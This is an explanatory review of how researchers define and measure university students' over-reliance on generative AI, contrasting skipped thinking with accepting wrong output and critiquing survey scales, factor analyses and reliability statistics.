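# Student over-reliance on generative AI: how it is measured, how it differs from critically evaluating AI output, and how both relate to learning

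## What counts as over-reliance when the aim is to learn

Generative AI tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini produce text, code or images in reply to a typed request. University students use them to explain concepts, summarise readings, and plan and sometimes write essays. Students over-rely on these tools when they hand over thinking that an exercise was meant to make them do, or when they accept output that they should have questioned. Concern about over-reliance has grown since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Researchers study it with questionnaires, records of what students typed and copied, and tests that students take without AI.

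Suppose two history students, Ruth and Daniel, each use a chatbot and hand in the same essay. Ruth read the sources, chose an argument, asked the chatbot to attack it and let the chatbot smooth her prose. Daniel typed in the essay question, skimmed the reply and submitted it. Only Ruth could defend every paragraph to her tutor, but a marker who sees only the essay will give them the same grade. *Generativism* (2026), a proposal for a learning theory suited to generative AI, makes the general point that learners can now produce essays and code that look just like the work of someone who understands the subject, so the work alone cannot show whether they learned.

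Asking the two students whether they used AI does not help either, because nearly all their classmates did too. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, of whom 95% had used AI in at least one way that academic year, up from 66% in the 2024 edition and 92% in 2025. The survey counted AI use broadly, giving students examples that included Google Translate and automatic captions on YouTube, but 94% had used generative AI to help prepare assessed work. They used it in very different ways. Of all respondents, 61% had asked AI to explain concepts, 25% had generated text and then edited it, and 12% had put AI-generated text straight into assessed work.

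Survey results elsewhere vary more. Nearly 90% of students use AI, according to a 2026 Digital Education Council survey that drew more than 45,000 responses from students and faculty in 35 countries (The College Fix, *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI*). In the United States, more than half of nearly 3,800 college students used AI in coursework at least weekly (The EDU Ledger, *Lumina Foundation-Gallup Survey Examines AI Use Among College Students*). At St. Olaf College, also in the United States, 28% of students said they had never used a generative AI tool during the school year (*2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey*).

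Some places still have students who don't use AI, but comparing them with users is a poor way to study over-reliance. At St. Olaf, students in humanities and interdisciplinary majors were the least likely to use AI, so a gap between users and non-users could be a gap between majors. The comparison also puts Ruth and Daniel in the same group. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, conclude that the question of whether students use generative AI "has lost its diagnostic value". Researchers need to look at how students use it, which requires a definition of using it badly.

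### Accepting wrong output, and skipping the thinking

The term over-reliance came to education from research on automation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of automation that could have helped "disuse." Misuse can lead operators to monitor a machine poorly or make biased decisions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give two examples. Pilots who trusted an Airbus A320's autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground.

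In research on AI advice, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. This definition lets researchers count cases of over-reliance. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 undergraduates 14 Python programming problems, each with a chatbot's suggestion for solving it. Six of the suggestions contained planted faults, such as a wrong loop condition or a missing parenthesis, and a student's over-reliance score was the share of those six that the student followed.

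Hossain and Nawmi point out that a student writing an essay with a chatbot has no single recommendation to accept or reject, and no signal of correctness against which to score the choice. More fundamentally, a correct answer is not enough when the aim is to learn. When a doctor follows correct advice from a machine, the patient gets the right treatment, which is the purpose. But a student who copies a correct answer defeats the purpose of the exercise, because the teacher set the problem so that the student would learn by working on it.

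Lodge and Loble (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, explain that loss through cognitive load theory, an account of teaching based on the limits of human memory. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is small. Learning means building material into long-term memory, which takes effort. Some of the effort in a task is incidental, such as puzzling out confusing instructions, and removing it does no harm. The rest is intrinsic to the material. Psychologists call the useful kind of struggle a "desirable difficulty". For instance, students who produce a word from a cue remember it better than students who reread it. A student who asks AI to write an essay skips the recalling, analysing and combining that the essay was meant to exercise, even if everything the AI writes is true.

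*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong or delegating to the system when delegation is undesirable, which covers both problems. The paper adds that over-reliance is typically unintentional and results from misplaced trust. That fits the pilots better than it fits Daniel, because over-reliance in education can be deliberate, and he may know that he was supposed to write the essay himself.

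So a student can check every fact and still over-rely. Suppose Daniel goes back, checks every date and citation in his essay, and corrects the two that are wrong. He would then score zero on a count like the one Pitts and colleagues used, because he has accepted no false output. But the chatbot still chose the thesis, the evidence and the order of the argument. If the assignment was meant to make him practise those choices, he has not practised them. Ruth might have accepted a single wrong date from the chatbot. She would have over-relied on that point but lost very little learning. The gap between the two measures, errors accepted and thinking skipped, is likely to widen as AI tools improve, because more accurate tools give students fewer errors to accept without reducing the thinking they can skip.

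The education definition also has a weakness, because it depends on knowing what the student needed to do. Lodge and Loble give grammar checking as an example of harmless help because it frees attention for the argument, but grammar is what a beginners' French class is meant to teach. Click records from a student writing an essay and a student in the French class would look the same, and only someone who knew the purpose of each exercise could tell which student had over-relied.

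### Trust, offloading, dependence and cheating

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an AI tool's output. Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See define as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They stress that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. For example, an operator who trusts a machine may not have time to switch it on, and a student who doubts a chatbot's answer may hand it in anyway because the deadline is an hour away. A questionnaire about trust therefore measures one likely cause of over-reliance and can't replace a measure of the behaviour.

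Cognitive offloading means passing mental work to something outside one's head, such as a to-do list or a calculator. The term is neutral. Offloading becomes over-reliance only when students pass on work they needed to do themselves to learn, so a finding that students offload a lot to AI does not by itself show harm.

AI dependence is a lasting disposition in which a student feels unable to work without AI or to cut down on it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from overdependence, a pattern that can build up with long use. Either can arise without the other. Dependence also differs from heavy use, since a student can use AI for hours and still feel able to work without it or cut down. Alqahtani (2026), in *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students*, asked 227 students in Riyadh how long they used AI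 each day, and separately asked whether they struggled to finish work without it, felt anxious when it was unavailable or used it more than they had intended.

Cheating is breaking the rules of an assessment, and the rules vary. Ruth would be cheating on a course that bans AI outright, even though she did her own thinking. Daniel might break no rule on a course that requires students to use AI, but he would still learn little. Hossain and Nawmi criticise academic integrity policies for grouping very different kinds of AI use into one category of misconduct. Students also disagree about which uses are acceptable. In Stephenson and Armstrong's poll, 15% considered it acceptable to put AI-generated text directly into assessed work.

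### Judging the output and judging oneself

Self-regulated learning is how students manage their own study. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the psychologist Barry Zimmerman's model of it, which has three phases. In forethought, the learner works out what the task demands, sets goals and plans. In performance, the learner does the work and tracks their progress. In self-reflection, the learner judges the result, works out why it went well or badly and adjusts for next time. A chatbot can take over part of any phase by drafting the plan, writing the paragraphs, or comparing the draft with the marking criteria and reporting what is missing.

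A student who has the chatbot do that last job loses practice at self-evaluation, which means judging their own understanding and work. Critical evaluation is a different skill, which involves checking, questioning and correcting the AI's output. A student can be good at judging whether a paragraph is true but bad at judging whether they could explain it to someone tomorrow, or the reverse. Daniel's fact-checking was good critical evaluation, but it gave him no information about what he himself knew.

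Students' self-evaluation may suffer when they use generative AI. Lodge and Loble describe an "illusion of competence", in which learners mistake the ease of reading a fluent text for deep understanding. Microsoft (2025), in a review of research on generative AI and learning, reports that students who use these tools can be overconfident about their mastery of a skill. Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment in which medical students worked through virtual patient cases, some alone, some with lecturers' feedback, some with an AI diagnostic tool, and some with both the tool and feedback. Those who had only the tool scored lowest and were the most confident. The summary gives no scores or group sizes, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it is.

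Alqahtani's survey is loosely consistent with this pattern. Students who reported more AI dependence also reported more academic self-efficacy, meaning confidence that they can cope with academic demands. Finishing tasks with AI may increase that confidence, as Alqahtani suggests, without improving what students can do alone. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether this happens.

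### Why assisted work and unassisted tests diverge

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that doing well during practice is weak evidence of learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as the temporary changes in knowledge or behaviour observable during or just after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that support later recall and use in new situations. The two can move in opposite directions. Practising one thing repeatedly in one block usually produces faster gains in the session, while spreading the practice out usually produces better retention, so students who judge a study method by how well the session went will tend to choose the one that produces less lasting learning.

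A grade for AI-assisted work reflects both the student and the tool. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, cite a study in which undergraduates gave better feedback on each other's work with AI assistance, but the improvement shrank once the assistance was gone. A test taken without AI removes the tool's contribution and shows what the student retained. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, 117 university students revised an essay with ChatGPT, a human expert, writing analytics tools or no extra help. The ChatGPT group improved their essays most, but their knowledge gains and their ability to apply that knowledge elsewhere did not differ significantly from the other groups'.

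Students report a similar gap. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 74.7% of students said generative AI had improved their assignment grades and 61.4% said it had improved their exam grades. These are students' impressions, and part of the gap may arise because exams often forbid the tool, as one interviewee said.

However, students' performance with AI and their performance without it do not always diverge. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, then tested everyone without it. Students who had access scored higher, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.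 This is roughly the difference between Ruth and Daniel.

### Four statistical terms

In the programming study by Pitts and colleagues, students' ratings of their own over-reliance had a correlation of 0.355 with how often they followed the faulty suggestions. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two measurements rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Squaring it gives the share of variation the two have in common, here about 13%. Trust in the chatbot after the task had a correlation of 0.441 with over-reliance. Trust may have led students to accept bad suggestions, or it may have stayed high because they didn't notice the suggestions were bad.

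Yan and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis that pooled 69 studies and put the benefit of generative AI for students' academic performance at about 0.7 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 marks, the benefit would be about 7 marks. Yan and colleagues think the figure probably reflects success on the immediate task more than learning.

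A scale's reliability is how consistently its questions measure the same thing, usually expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Alqahtani's nine questions on dependence scored 0.837 on Cronbach's alpha and 0.940 on McDonald's omega, two common formulas for reliability. High reliability does not prove that the questions measure dependence, since nine questions about enjoying chatbots could agree with one another just as well.

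When Hossain and Nawmi surveyed 382 undergraduates, the questions about evaluating AI output and the questions about handing whole writing tasks to AI formed separate factors. A factor is an underlying trait that researchers infer from questions whose answers tend to vary together. Because the two factors are separate, a student's score on one does not determine their score on the other.

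## Turning over-reliance into survey questions: task strategy, self-evaluation and use behaviour

Few students could say whether they over-rely on AI, because they would have to know what a task should have taught them, which parts of that thinking they skipped, and whether skipping them harmed their learning. Researchers therefore ask about more specific things that students can notice in themselves. Questions about task strategy cover how students approach a task, including which parts they hand to AI, when and why. Questions about self-evaluation cover whether students check their own understanding and could do the work without AI. Questions about use behaviour cover how often students use AI, what for, and how much of its output they keep unchanged.

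### Task strategy: what students hand over, when and why

The most direct questions about task strategy come from research on students who avoid work. In 2004 Dowson and McInerney published a questionnaire on students' goals that included six statements about work avoidance. The Metacognitive Laziness Scale adapts those six statements to measure metacognitive laziness, the habit of leaving goal-setting, error-spotting and reflection to an AI tool. A statement about choosing easy options at school became one about choosing AI for assignments "so I don't have to think too hard". Another reads "I avoid challenging learning tasks when AI can do them for me", and a third is about turning to AI instead of working out one's own ways of studying. Students rate each statement from 1 (not at all true of me) to 5 (very true of me).

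The developers tried the scale on 144 students at a Hong Kong university, most of them in nursing, pharmacy or medicine. The average score was 2.70. Students with higher scores were more likely to say that they felt bored in class (correlation 0.50) and only pretended to work (0.46). Scores were almost unrelated to how hard students said they worked. The scale may be measuring withdrawal from study, as its developers intended, but it may also be measuring candour, because a student willing to admit to laziness is probably also willing to admit to boredom. The developers did not compare the scores with anything the students had done with AI.

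Another problem is that a statement like the one about assignments ties a behaviour to a motive. In *From shortcut to study partner*, Carroll reports a survey of 199 students at Maastricht University in the Netherlands. Almost half admitted to sometimes outsourcing academic work to generative AI with "little to no thought", mainly because they lacked time, saw little value in the task, or didn't understand the material. A student who had a chatbot summarise a reading because they couldn't follow it has skipped the thinking, but could truthfully say they weren't trying to avoid thinking hard. It is safer to ask what the student handed over and, in a separate question, why.

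The laziness scale also leaves out timing. *Learning-centred use of generative AI and later academic functioning* included six survey questions about uses of AI that its designers considered good for learning. Several referred to a particular moment in a task, such as using AI to organise ideas and steps before starting, to get hints when stuck, or to inspect wording or logic before submitting. These questions are easier to answer because students can picture the moment. But some of the uses could count as over-reliance under the definition based on skipped thinking. If an essay is supposed to teach planning, a student who has AI organise the ideas before starting has skipped that planning, yet gets a higher score for learning-centred use.

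To detect early reliance, where a student turns to AI before trying the problem, a survey item has to mention the student's own attempt. A student who struggled for an hour and one who gave up after ten seconds could both agree with "I use AI when I'm stuck."

Questions about motive have a different weakness, in that students don't always do what they intended. For *From cognitive outsourcing to reallocation*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 38 undergraduates in Japan and China about essay-type assignments and had them open their chat histories and explain each step. Sixteen used AI as an outsourcing tool to finish quickly, 31 as a learning assistant and eight as a partner for working through difficult ideas. These groups overlap because many students had several intentions. Some students who meant to learn still slipped into passive use, and a survey of their intentions alone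 would have recorded them as careful users.

### Self-evaluation: checking one's own understanding

Teachers worry that students will finish assignments without understanding them, and self-evaluation questions come closest to measuring this. These questions are also the easiest to confuse with questions about the AI. A student could truthfully agree with "I check whether the chatbot's answer is correct", which is about critical evaluation, and reject "I check whether I could explain the answer myself", which is about self-evaluation.

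Some surveys use AI dependence to gauge whether students could do the work alone. *Problematic reliance on generative AI among university students* combines four signs in one measure: a sense of overusing AI, difficulty limiting its use, interference with completing tasks independently, and unease or frustration when AI is unavailable. Only the interference items directly concern ability. Capable students may feel uneasy without AI out of habit or because of a tight deadline, while students who have never tried to write without it may feel no unease because they assume they could.

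This last possibility is a serious problem for any question about ability, because the students most likely to over-rely may also be the worst at judging what they can do. In the experiment with medical students, those who had only an AI tool scored lowest and felt most confident. To answer "Could you have written this without AI?", students have to make a prediction. It is more reliable to ask about an event, such as "After you finished, did you try to explain your main argument without looking at your essay or the chat?" Students may still misremember, but they don't have to estimate an ability they have never tested.

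### Borrowing from questionnaires about study habits

Many researchers borrow questions from questionnaires on self-regulated learning instead of writing new ones. These questionnaires have subscales, or groups of related questions, called "task strategies" and "self-evaluation". *Measuring self-regulation in online and blended learning environments* (Barnard, Lan and colleagues, 2009) introduced a well-known one, the Online Self-Regulated Learning Questionnaire. It has 24 statements in six subscales, and the other four cover goal setting, time management, help-seeking and arranging a place to study. Students rate their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale.

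The subscale labels match the vocabulary of over-reliance, but the statements under them don't. Na, Jeong and colleagues (2025) print all 24 of the questionnaire's statements in *A Cross-Cultural Examination of the Online Self-regulated Learning Questionnaire*. The four task strategies are taking more thorough notes for online courses, reading materials aloud to fight distraction, preparing questions before an online discussion, and working extra problems. The self-evaluation subscale includes "I ask myself a lot of questions about the course material", a statement about summarising what one has learned to test one's understanding, and two about talking to classmates to find out how one is doing and whether they are learning something different. None of the 24 mentions AI, as the questionnaire was published 13 years before ChatGPT.

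These subscales measure good study habits, so a low score is only indirect evidence of over-reliance. A student who never reads aloud, takes few notes and does no extra problems would score low on task strategies even if they had never used a chatbot. Daniel could take excellent notes in lectures, work extra problems for another course and still submit an essay written by a chatbot. A researcher who interprets a low score as over-reliance has to assume that students with weak study habits use AI to compensate, which is often what the study is meant to test.

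The subscales also have technical problems. Na and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 571 Korean students in an online mathematics course and found that self-evaluation worked better as two factors, one for judging oneself by one's own methods and one for comparing oneself with classmates. An average of all four statements therefore mixes how much students check their own learning with how sociable they are. When Jansen and colleagues built a questionnaire for online courses out of existing ones, every statistical model they tried fitted the answers better without the task strategies scale. According to *Online Self-Regulated Learning Questionnaire*, an entry in the EdInstruments directory of educational measures, several statements may not work the same way across ethnic groups, across genders, or for students who are the first in their family to attend university.

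Na and colleagues also found that many students with weaker self-regulation chose "neutral" or "agree", and conclude that these students tend to overestimate their skills. However, the study estimated self-regulation from the same answers, with no outside record of how students studied, so the pattern could just mean that the statements are easy to agree with. Either way, the questionnaire would make some weak self-regulators look average.

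In the widely reported *The relationship between students' self-regulated learning skills and technology acceptance of GenAI*, Mirriahi, Marrone and colleagues (2025) surveyed 435 students at an Australian and a Canadian university in 2023. They asked about motivation, confidence, persistence and seeking support in study generally, using statements such as "No matter how I am feeling, I persevere with my study". They then related the answers to attitudes towards AI, chiefly whether students found it useful and easy to use. They did not measure over-reliance or learning. A high score for usefulness need not indicate over-reliance, since a student can find AI useful because it explains things well or because it writes the essay.

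Mansfield's press release, *Does artificial intelligence help uni students learn smarter or just faster?*, goes further than the paper. It quotes one of the researchers as saying that students who are confident and persist through challenges tend to find AI useful, and another as saying that students with strong self-regulation use it for deeper learning. In the paper, persistence had a correlation of only 0.013 with finding AI useful. After Mirriahi and colleagues accounted for the other traits, such as interest in the subject, the link became negative, with students one standard deviation more persistent rating AI about a fifth of a standard deviation less useful. When they separately analysed students who used AI for university work and those who used it only for other purposes, the negative link was too weak in both groups to rule out chance. The survey collected no data on deeper learning.

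Some researchers have rewritten the borrowed statements to refer to AI. In *Enhancing or Hindering?*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave 1,024 Chinese undergraduates a 21-statement scale with the same six subscales. One statement was "When using GenAI for learning, I set completion standards for my learning tasks". They measured frequency of AI use separately and tested the students' critical, creative and computational thinking. Among students who regulated their learning poorly, those who used AI more often scored lower on all three. Among students who regulated it well, those who used AI more often scored higher in critical and computational thinking. The study can't show whether the AI use or the difference in scores came first, but a single result for the whole sample would have hidden the opposite patterns in the two groups.

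Rewriting survey questions can also add material unrelated to over-reliance. *Development and validation of the AI-enhanced Self-Regulated Learning (AI-SRL) scale* (Ayaz, Karataş and Yüce, 2026) presents 22 statements in five groups: AI competence, learning awareness, learning strategies, engagement and efficiency, and ethical collaboration. A low total might come from clumsiness with the tools or carelessness about privacy, neither of which is over-reliance. Studies of over-reliance that use such a scale should report a separate score for each group of statements.

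Another option is to measure study habits and over-reliance side by side. The survey in *From enhancement to over-reliance* has 11 statements on self-regulated learning, five on critically evaluating AI and five on over-reliance. Researchers can use it to test whether the three are related, but the over-reliance statements came from studies of technology dependence and may measure dependence more than skipped thinking. All three sets also use the same scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so students who tend to agree with any statement would score high on all of them, making the three look more closely related than they are.

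### Use behaviour: how often, for what, and how much stays unchanged

Frequency of use is the simplest thing to ask about but the least informative by itself. It is still worth recording, because without it researchers can't tell whether an outcome is linked to dependence or just to heavy use. For this reason, Li, Zhang and Yang (2026) adjusted for frequency of use when they analysed dependence among 982 students in Guangdong, China, in *Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students*.

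How much AI output a student keeps is more informative. Zuin and Donadel (2026), in *From Critical Thinking to Passive Acceptance*, surveyed 383 Italian university students, recruited mainly through social media and WhatsApp groups. The 332 who had used generative AI for study in the past three months answered a question about each of six academic tasks. For text generation, such as writing an essay or thesis chapter, the question was "how often do you use the generated output without making substantial revisions?", with answers from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

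Students could also answer that they had never used AI for that task. Without this option, a student who never asks AI for essay text and a student who asks for it and rewrites every sentence would both have to choose "never". Zuin and Donadel excluded students who had never used AI for a task from that task's average.

| Task | Students who had used AI for it | Average (1 = never unrevised, 5 = always) |
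|---|---|---|
| Creating quizzes | 212 | 3.15 |
| Receiving feedback | 229 | 2.97 |
| Searching for information | 308 | 2.89 |
| Revising the student's own text | 258 | 2.75 |
| Generating ideas | 295 | 2.57 |
| Generating text | 265 | 2.06 |

The most worrying behaviour, submitting generated text unchanged as Daniel did, had the lowest average. The tasks with the highest averages are less worrying. A student who takes a practice quiz exactly as the chatbot wrote it loses little and may learn a lot from answering it, and accepting corrected punctuation is usually harmless. Zuin and Donadel deliberately treated the six answers as separate behaviours instead of adding them up.

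They did not pilot the questions or have experts review them, and the wording has problems. "Substantial" is open to interpretation, and the paper elsewhere describes the same answers as measuring output used with no personal modification, a stricter standard. It is also unclear what a student would "revise" in feedback on their own essay.

Zuin and Donadel examined whether students who are inclined to think critically keep less AI output unchanged, and whether decision fatigue, the mental tiredness that follows many decisions, weakens that tendency. Students with higher critical thinking scores reported keeping less output unchanged in all six tasks, but the link was statistically significant only for information search. Fatigue alone did not predict unchanged use, but the link with critical thinking depended on it in some tasks. When students had AI revise their own text, higher critical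 thinking was associated with less unchanged use among students with low fatigue and more among those with high fatigue. For feedback, critical thinking was linked to unchanged use only among less tired students.

These two results held up under strict corrections for testing six tasks at once. The results for quizzes and information search held up only under a lenient correction, and there was no such effect for generating ideas or text. Where there were effects, the models explained only about 6% to 9% of the differences between students. The reversal for text revision is also hard to explain if tiredness merely switches off critical thinking, because there should then be no link. Zuin and Donadel suggest that tired students may sensibly decide that checking isn't worth the effort, which may be true for punctuation.

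### Two students with the same frequency of use

Suppose a survey asks two students, Ruth and Daniel, about their last essay. Both used a chatbot on four days. Ruth wrote her own draft and accepted nearly all of the chatbot's changes to her prose. Daniel had the chatbot write the essay and submitted it. The survey has two questions in the style of Zuin and Donadel and two new ones about planning and understanding, all answered on a scale from 1 (never or not at all) to 5 (always or completely).

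| Question | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which you used AI for this essay | 4 | 4 |
| Kept AI-generated text without substantial revision | Did not use AI for this | 5 |
| Kept AI's revisions of your own text without substantial change | 5 | Did not use AI for this |
| Average of the two questions above | 5 | 5 |
| Chose the main argument before opening the chatbot | 5 | 1 |
| Explained the argument afterwards without looking at the essay | 5 | 1 |

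Daniel and Ruth gave the same answer to the frequency question and have the same average for unchanged output. Coding "did not use AI for this" as 1 would lower both averages to 3, so they would still be tied. Their separate answers differ, because Daniel kept generated text and Ruth kept edits to text she had written. Their answers about planning and understanding are at opposite ends of the scale.

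In a course on English prose style, however, Ruth's 5 for accepting revisions would be the worrying answer.

### Recall period, named task, response scale and wording

Students forget how they used AI, so a survey needs to specify the period it covers. Zuin and Donadel chose three months, while Stephenson and Armstrong's UK poll covered an academic year. The Metacognitive Laziness Scale gives no period, which encourages students to describe what they are like in general. A shorter period makes answers more accurate but may miss the deadlines when students rely on AI most. Mirriahi and colleagues dealt with this by surveying students near the end of the semester, after major assessments were due. Another option is to ask about the most recent assignment and have students look at their chat history as they answer, as Yan, Cui and colleagues did in their interviews.

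Naming a task also makes answers easier to interpret. In Carroll's survey, 87% of students described using AI as a "knowledgeable friend" or "personal tutor". If that figure and the "almost half" who admitted outsourcing both refer to the whole sample, then roughly a third or more of the students did both. Those students would have to average two kinds of behaviour to answer a question about "your use of AI". But naming tasks lengthens the survey, since six tasks with four questions each make 24 questions.

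The choice between frequency and agreement scales affects what a score means. "I use AI for my course projects" is a poor item on an agreement scale, because a student who used it once for each project can agree as strongly as one who used it every day. Frequency scales avoid this problem, but "always" describes a proportion of occasions. A student who used AI twice and kept the output unexamined both times scores 5, while a student who used it 50 times and kept the output unexamined 25 times might score 3, despite keeping far more unexamined text. Researchers who care about the total need a count as well as a proportion.

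Loaded wording can distort answers too. Two students with identical habits may answer "Do you use AI too much?" differently because each has to decide what counts as too much. Words such as "lazy" or "without thinking" also make it obvious which answer sounds better. Questions work better when they offer several ordinary options that all sound acceptable. For example, the question "Who chose the main argument of your last essay?" could offer "I chose it before using AI", "I chose from ideas the AI suggested", "I used the argument the AI gave me" and "I didn't use AI for this essay".

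Neutral wording won't remove students' incentive to hide how they use AI. In Carroll's survey, a third of the students who admitted to outsourcing considered it cheating, compared with over 80% of those who said they didn't do it. Part of that gap is probably because students avoid what they think is cheating, but part may be because students who think it is cheating are less willing to admit it. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and the Responsible Use of Generative AI* (León Luyo, Marquez-Yauri and colleagues, 2026) cites research at a public university in the Peruvian Andes where students disclosed less AI use to the institution than they acknowledged privately, partly out of fear of judgement. The paper treats every answer in its own survey of 820 Peruvian undergraduates as evidence of what students report doing. An anonymous survey that students take outside the course they are describing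 should get more honest answers, but it can't be matched to their grades or chat records without some form of code.

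## Choosing and checking a published scale

A published scale is a set of questions that its developers have already tested together. Using one saves researchers from writing their own questions and makes results easier to compare across studies. But developers use the word "validated" for very different amounts of testing, and scales with similar names can measure different things. Anyone choosing a scale needs to know what its developers meant to measure, whom they tested it on and which tests they left out.

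### Writing the items and finding the factors

Developers usually start by defining what the scale should measure. They write more items (questions or statements) than they need, and experts identify those that are unclear, repetitive or off the subject. A large sample then answers the remaining items. In an exploratory factor analysis, the developers look for factors without deciding beforehand which items belong together. In a confirmatory factor analysis, they choose the grouping beforehand and measure how well it accounts for the pattern of answers. The confirmatory stage should use new respondents, because a grouping derived from one set of answers partly reflects chance patterns in that set.

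Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring undergraduate students' reliance on generative AI during problem-solving*, followed this order with undergraduates in Singapore. They wanted to study open-ended tasks, so their items describe behaviour without scoring it as right or wrong. In a summary for their university, Hou and colleagues explain that they planned the items around three stages of problem-solving (identifying the problem, exploring information and producing a solution) and around whether students relied on AI, themselves or their peers. An exploratory analysis of 800 responses, which students gave after a coding and game-design task involving a 3D maze, produced four factors:

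- Reflective use: revising prompts, reading the replies critically and using AI to improve one's own first draft.
- Cautious use: spotting errors, recognising that AI is imperfect and sometimes discarding its output.
- Thoughtless use: copying the task description into the chatbot, or pasting its output into the solution without major changes.
- Collaborative use: discussing AI output with group mates and helping one another to correct it.

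Confirmatory analyses of another 730 responses to the maze task and 1,173 responses to a policy-drafting task showed adequate fit. These are counts of responses, not students, and all came from first- and second-year students on a digital literacy course at one university. The four factors therefore held for two kinds of assignment, but might not hold at another university. Scores for reflective, thoughtless and collaborative use were all higher for the maze than for the policy task, so an evaluator comparing a coding course with a policy course could mistake a difference between assignments for a difference between students.

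Hou and colleagues also compared survey answers with students' chat histories, but only for high-scoring groups. The comparison provides little evidence about other students, including any who pasted in the chatbot's answer and denied it.

Hossain and Nawmi instead started from theory, defining four ways of relying on AI in academic writing before they wrote any items for their GenAI Reliance Types Scale. Strategic reliance means planning one's use of AI and checking its output. Instrumental reliance means giving AI limited tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence. Dialogic reliance means developing ideas with AI over a long exchange. Dependent reliance means outsourcing whole writing tasks to AI with little scrutiny. Three faculty members reviewed a pool of 25 items. The researchers then dropped three that duplicated others and two that fitted the definitions poorly, leaving 20.

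Some of the surviving items are still awkward for anyone studying over-reliance. Using AI to outline an essay before drafting counts as Instrumental, as does using it to rephrase sentences, even when planning is what the exercise is meant to teach. The four Dependent items cover accepting output by default, revising it little, rarely questioning its accuracy and feeling uneasy about starting without AI. A student's Dependent score therefore combines three habits with a feeling that is a sign of AI dependence.

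### Why four types became five factors

The answers of the 382 students in the main survey did not fit the four types. Hossain and Nawmi judged fit partly by the comparative fit index (CFI), which sets a model against a baseline that assumes no item is related to any other:

CFI = 1 − (excess misfit of the model ÷ excess misfit of the baseline)

The four-factor model's CFI was 0.795, below the 0.90 conventionally considered acceptable. CFI is one minus the ratio of the model's excess misfit to that of a baseline model. Excess misfit is the chi-square statistic, which grows as the model's predictions depart from the data, minus the degrees of freedom, which is roughly the misfit that chance alone would produce. The four-factor model had a chi-square of 1,077.4 and 164 degrees of freedom, so its excess misfit was about 913. This is about a fifth of the baseline model's excess misfit, which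 the published figures imply was about 4,460.

The poor fit came from the Strategic reliance factor, which combined four items on planning (Deliberate Use) with four on checking (Critical Evaluation). Students scored much higher on checking than on planning (averages of 5.11 and 3.54 on a 7-point scale), and the two scores had a correlation of only 0.30. A student may check every fact in a chatbot's reply without having set objectives for using it. Treating planning and checking as one trait made the model predict strong correlations between items that were only weakly correlated. When Hossain and Nawmi split them into separate factors, excess misfit fell to about 375 and the CFI rose to 0.916, which is acceptable but not excellent.

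Readers should not compare these figures across papers, because the estimation method affects them. When Hossain and Nawmi also estimated their models with a method designed for ordered answer options, the failed four-factor model had a CFI of 0.938, and even a single-factor model reached 0.913. Comparing how well the chosen model and its alternatives fit the same data is more informative.

The evidence for separating Instrumental from Dialogic reliance is weaker than Hossain and Nawmi suggest. They report that merging the two lowers the CFI by 0.135, but their merged model also combined planning and checking into one factor, which alone accounts for 0.121 of the drop. With planning and checking combined in both models, separating Instrumental from Dialogic raised the CFI only from 0.781 to 0.795. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*,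 ran an exploratory analysis on the same students, and the Instrumental and Dialogic items fell into one factor. None of the six models in the later paper merged Instrumental and Dialogic while keeping planning and checking separate, so this obvious alternative remains untested.

The two papers' samples overlap, which also weakens the confirmation. Hossain's exploratory analysis had already separated planning from checking in these students' answers, so the later analysis did not test the split on new students. Hossain and Nawmi say the five-factor structure needs replication in an independent sample.

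### Reliability and comparisons between groups

A scale's reliability depends on how many items it has and how strongly they correlate with one another. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, Cronbach's alpha is approximately *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The four Dependent items have an average correlation of 0.65, which gives an alpha of 0.88. A 22-item scale with an average correlation of 0.23 has almost the same alpha. A high alpha for a long scale is therefore weak evidence that its items measure one thing.

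The five factors of the GenAI Reliance Types Scale have alphas from 0.74 to 0.88. Deliberate Use has the lowest, largely because of one item about avoiding AI unless it serves objectives the student has already set. The factor's other three items describe using AI, so a student who rarely uses it might agree with that item but not the others. Hou and colleagues report an alpha of 0.84 for their whole scale, but Hossain and Nawmi note that its lowest subscale alpha is 0.65. The subscale alphas matter more, since a total that mixed thoughtless with cautious use would be hard to interpret.

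Alpha also does not measure whether students would give similar answers a month later. Hossain and Nawmi have not yet tested this, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure change.

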